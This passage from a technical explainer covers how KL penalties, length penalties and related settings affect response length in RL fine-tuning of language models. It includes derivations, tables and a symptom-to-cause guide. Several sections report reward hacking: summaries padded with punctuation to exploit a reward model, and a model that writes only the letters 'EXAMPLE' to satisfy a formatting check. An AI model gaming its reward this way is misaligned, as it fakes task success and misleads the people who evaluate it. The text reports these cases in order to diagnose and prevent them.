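Average length is also misleading when many answers reach the token limit. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, 40% of answers reach it, and the others average 500, the overall average is 700 whether the cut-off answers needed 1,001 tokens or would never have ended. The share of cut-off answers therefore needs its own plot, and a test with a higher limit shows how long those answers would run.

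For reasoning models, the lengths of the reasoning and the final answer should be measured separately. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), the reasoning stayed about the same length during training without a length penalty, while the final answers grew rapidly. With the penalty, both grew at a reasonable rate.

### Runs that differ in one setting

Logs can suggest a cause, but testing it requires runs that differ only in the placement of the KL term, the entropy coefficient or $\beta$. Runs that compare placements should also have the same drift per token, as described earlier.

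An experiment in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) shows that several seeds are necessary. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event allowed two correct phrasings, such as one with an optional "that" and one without, so the experiment could measure a preference for fewer tokens while holding the content fixed. It used $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.04$, several length-penalty strengths, and three seeds.

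With neither a KL penalty nor a length penalty, the runs used the shorter phrasing between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the seed, so a single pair of runs could have suggested a strong length incentive in either direction. With any length penalty and no KL penalty, every run settled on the shorter phrasing. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the preference for the shorter phrasing rose more gradually as the length penalty increased.

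### Dividing the KL by length

If the KL penalty in the reward makes answers too short, one remedy is to divide each answer's summed log-ratio by its length. (*MiniLLM* did something similar, but only for the part of the return after the current token.) Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\right].$$

With fixed drift per token, every length now has the same penalty for drift. But the optimum changes too. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives

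$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{T\,(R(x,y)-m)}{\beta} - 1,$$

where $m$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ordinary optimum had no $T$ on the right-hand side. Here, a long answer with a good score may drift further in total than a short one with the same score.

Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, derived a closely related optimum. They replace the reference probability of each answer with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, solve the usual KL-regularised problem, and then reverse the replacement. The result is

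$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = T\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)\right),$$

which has the same form without the −1.

The next table shows all three optima for the earlier example, where polite answers score 1 and plain ones score 0. The coefficient is 0.5 for the ordinary penalty. For the other two it is 75, which is 0.5 times the average length.

| Answer | Reference | Ordinary KL | KL divided by length | Grinsztajn and colleagues |
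|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, plain | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 100 tokens, polite | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 tokens, plain | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 200 tokens, polite | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Both long answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Both averaged versions favour long answers, even though length doesn't affect the score. In the last column, the polite answer's log-ratio is 0.75 at 100 tokens and 1.49 at 200. The same shift occurs whenever scores vary but are unrelated to length, because the factor $T$ raises the probability of good long answers by more than it lowers that of bad ones.

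If every answer had the same score, the optimal policy under Grinsztajn and colleagues' method would equal the reference model, whereas dividing the KL directly by length would still produce long answers 65% of the time. With direct division, the policy can earn reward by making short answers rarer than they are under the reference, because the short answers' negative log-ratios are divided by their length of 100 tokens and the long answers' positive ones by 200. K1 has the same bias towards length in a loss averaged within each answer.

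Grinsztajn and colleagues tested averaging in DPO and in IPO, a similar method, by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarise Reddit posts. The best coefficients they list for DPO are 3 with averaging and 0.1 without it, and those for IPO are 0.3 and 0.01. The coefficient is 30 times larger with averaging for both methods, which is roughly what the formula predicts for summaries of a few dozen tokens.

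Summaries from the averaged versions were shorter at first, and over the first one and a half epochs (passes through the data) these versions achieved higher rewards at a given length. But their summaries reached a higher peak length after two epochs. By then all the methods had begun to exploit the reward model, and the averaged versions did so more, producing summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation.

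*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* also found that length-normalised DPO reduces average response length. Neither result comes from a test of a KL penalty in RLHF. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers and sums the log-ratios over each answer's tokens, so a longer preferred answer can widen the gap between the sums with less change per token. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, which doesn't exist when a policy trains on its own answers against a separate reward.

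### An explicit cost per token

A designer who wants shorter answers can subtract a cost $c$ for every token and keep the ordinary KL penalty. The objective is then $\mathbb{E}[R - cT] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, and its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(R(x,y)-cT)/\beta}.$$

When scores are unrelated to length, a length penalty of $c$ per token multiplies the reference model's probability of length $n$ by $e^{-(c/\beta)n}$. The KL penalty with a fixed drift of $d$ nats per token multiplies it by $e^{-dn}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, a length penalty of 0.0005 per token therefore has the same effect as a drift of 0.01 nats per token.

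The designer chooses $c$, whereas $d$ depends on the task and the model and can change during training. The explicit length penalty also shortens answers at the unrestricted optimum, which the KL penalty alone doesn't do. A negative $c$ of the right size can offset a KL penalty that makes answers too short.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) tested a fixed per-token penalty on a model that describes an object in a picture so that a listener can find it. The penalty was 0.05 for every token except EOS, with rewards scaled to between −1 and 1. The average description shrank from 19.7 to 9.5 words, while the listener's accuracy fell only from 61.9% to 61.1%. In the paper's update, a token's weight includes no penalty but its own, so the penalty for continuing is 0.05 regardless of how many tokens follow.

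*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward model's score alone, and the model learned to add its own questions and answer them. The paper then strengthened the KL penalty and added a length penalty that reduced the reward of answers that were too long compared with a larger model's answer to the same prompt.

| Training | Length, Russian benchmark | Score | Length, company benchmark | Score |
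|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1,388 | 74.9 | 308 | 54.8 |
| GRPO, length penalty | 1,274 | 82.7 | 362 | 59.1 |
| GRPO, length penalty, stronger KL | 1,220 | 86.0 | 320 | 58.3 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 shortened answers by 4% on one benchmark and 12% on the other. Every run in the table with the higher $\beta$ also used a length penalty, so the table doesn't show whether the KL penalty alone could have controlled length.

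### How length penalties fail

A fixed penalty per token can give a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long correct one. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each token subtracts 0.001, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns −0.5 and a wrong one of 10 tokens earns −0.01. Li and colleagues found that additive penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. GRPO's normalisation makes the problem worse because it cancels the penalty's coefficient in groups where every answer has the same task score, as it does for a KL penalty in the reward.

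One way to avoid this is to penalise only correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a version with the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{T-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right),$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of correct answers to the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at most 1, a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one.

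The method can still shorten answers too much on easier problems while shortening them much less on harder ones. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, a version with $\alpha = 0.2$ cut average length on MATH problems from 5,788 tokens to 1,265, and accuracy fell from 87.2% to 60.5%. On the harder AIME problems, length fell only from 12,885 tokens to 10,412. Li and colleagues' own multiplicative method kept accuracy at 88.7% on MATH with 2,405 tokens.

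The simplest penalty gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that its poor reputation comes from the training algorithm. They trained distilled reasoning models with a limit of 4,000 tokens and found three problems:

- Cutting off answers made rewards noisier, which biased GRPO's normalised advantages. Normalising over the whole batch recovered some of the lost accuracy.
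- Entropy collapsed. PPO-style clipping was discarding updates to unlikely words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning. A higher clipping threshold kept those updates.
- Early in training, all 16 answers to about half of the prompts earned zero. Later, all 16 were correct for nearly 40% of prompts, mostly easy ones. The model settled at about 2,000 tokens, half of what the limit allowed, until they removed both kinds of prompt from each batch.

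With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's average output length over five benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose slightly on each. Liu and colleagues then tried other length penalties with the same training recipe. These changed the balance between length and accuracy, but none gave higher accuracy at the same length.

A length penalty can also change how a model writes. In the phrasing experiment, the preference for dropping "that" carried over to constructions the model hadn't seen in training. The paper argues that such compressed wording can be harder for people to read.

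### Training without a KL term

With $\beta = 0$, training does not penalise drift from the reference model. It maximises only $\mathbb{E}[R]$, so all policies that produce only top-scoring answers are equally good, whatever the lengths of those answers. One would therefore expect the wide spread between seeds in the phrasing experiment.

Removing the KL term can shorten answers as well as lengthen them. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* removed it from a run whose reward favoured brief descriptions. Average length fell to one or two tokens and entropy collapsed, while validation reward rose higher than with the KL penalty. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.02$, descriptions averaged about five words.

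Many recipes for reasoning models nevertheless omit the term. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the TRL documentation, lists settings for reproducing published methods:

| Recipe | $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 |
| INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | 0.001 |
| DAPO | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights whole answers | 0 |

DAPO controls length explicitly. With its limit of 20,480 tokens, answers up to 16,384 tokens have no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows steadily until it reaches 1 at the limit. DAPO also leaves cut-off answers out of the loss. This avoids penalizing good reasoning that was cut off, but it also means those answers don't train the policy to stop sooner.

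GLM-5 dropped the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference model at all, according to Lambert. As models use more tools, their developers worry more about differences between the sampling and training probabilities, and they mask tokens where the two differ too much. Masking protects against unreliable updates, but the policy's output lengths can still gradually move away from where they started. *RLP* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning during pretraining, found that a token-level KL term increased memory use and training time without improving overall accuracy.

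None of these sources reports how removing the KL term changed response length. Most of the recipes have no learned reward model to exploit, but a program that checks answers can also have loopholes. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, a model rewarded for following formatting rules earned higher rewards while its answers became much shorter. When asked a statistics question and told that the first letters of the lines must spell "EXAMPLE", the model wrote only those seven letters. The most effective remedy added to the reward when a reward model rated an answer above the average for a larger model's answers, and subtracted from it otherwise.

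### A very small coefficient

A small $\beta$ pulls the policy only weakly towards the reference model and gives very little protection against a length-biased reward model. In the chat runs of Li and colleagues, which used a $\beta$ of 0.001, answers at least doubled in length.

Lowering $\beta$ does not fully remove the KL penalty's own effect on length, because $\beta$ cancels when responses have equal scores. This happens at the optimum, and also in GRPO's normalisation if the penalty is part of the reward.

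### Exempting some tokens

Another option is to relax the penalty only where the policy most needs to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weight each token's KL term by how certain the reference model is at that prefix:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H_{\text{ref}}(s_t)}{H_{\max}}\right)^{b}\ell_t,$$

where $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's entropy, $H_{\max}$ its largest possible value, and $b$ a setting that controls how sharply the weight falls.

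A small GPT-2 learned in pretraining to add numbers of up to 7 digits, writing out each step, and then trained on 8-digit numbers with reinforcement learning. A few critical tokens decided whether an answer was right, and the model was unusually uncertain about them. With the weighted KL penalty, it learned to get these tokens right and reached much higher accuracy than with the ordinary penalty, which kept pulling their probabilities back towards the old values.

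Vassoyan and colleagues measured accuracy but not length, and the answers in their experiments follow a fixed layout that leaves little room for length to vary. In ordinary text, the reference model often gives substantial probability both to ending an answer and to adding another paragraph, and the weighting would relax the penalty on that choice too. A designer could avoid this by using the split given earlier to apply the weight only to the choice of token and keep the full penalty on the choice to stop or continue.

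The strength of the exemption also depends on vocabulary size. With 150,000 tokens, $H_{\max}$ is 11.9 nats, so a prefix with an entropy of 1.6 nats still has a weight of 0.87 when $b = 1$, falling to about 0.24 when $b = 10$.

### Matching symptoms to causes

The table also covers faults from earlier sections, including wrong generation settings and entropy bonuses.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
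|---|---|---|
| Summed KL rises while KL per token stays flat | Longer answers | Fit score against length for each prompt |
| Answers shorten only with the KL term in the reward | Penalties on later tokens | Move the term to a token-level loss and match the drift per token |
| Answers shorten with $\beta = 0$ under PPO | Value network too low on unfinished answers | Pretrain the value network, or compare its predictions with actual returns |
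| Reward rises while answers get shorter and less useful | Loophole in the reward | Read samples and score them with a different judge |
| Wrong answers grow much longer than correct ones | Loss averaged within each answer | Divide by a fixed constant instead |
| Average logged KL is clearly negative | Truncated sampling, a minimum length or unmasked padding | Use plain sampling and check the mask |
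| EOS probability falls at natural endings and many answers reach the limit | Entropy bonus, or different EOS tokens in distillation | Set the entropy coefficient to zero, or add up the probabilities of all ending tokens |
| Length differs widely between seeds | Reward that doesn't determine length | Run more seeds, with and without a small KL term |
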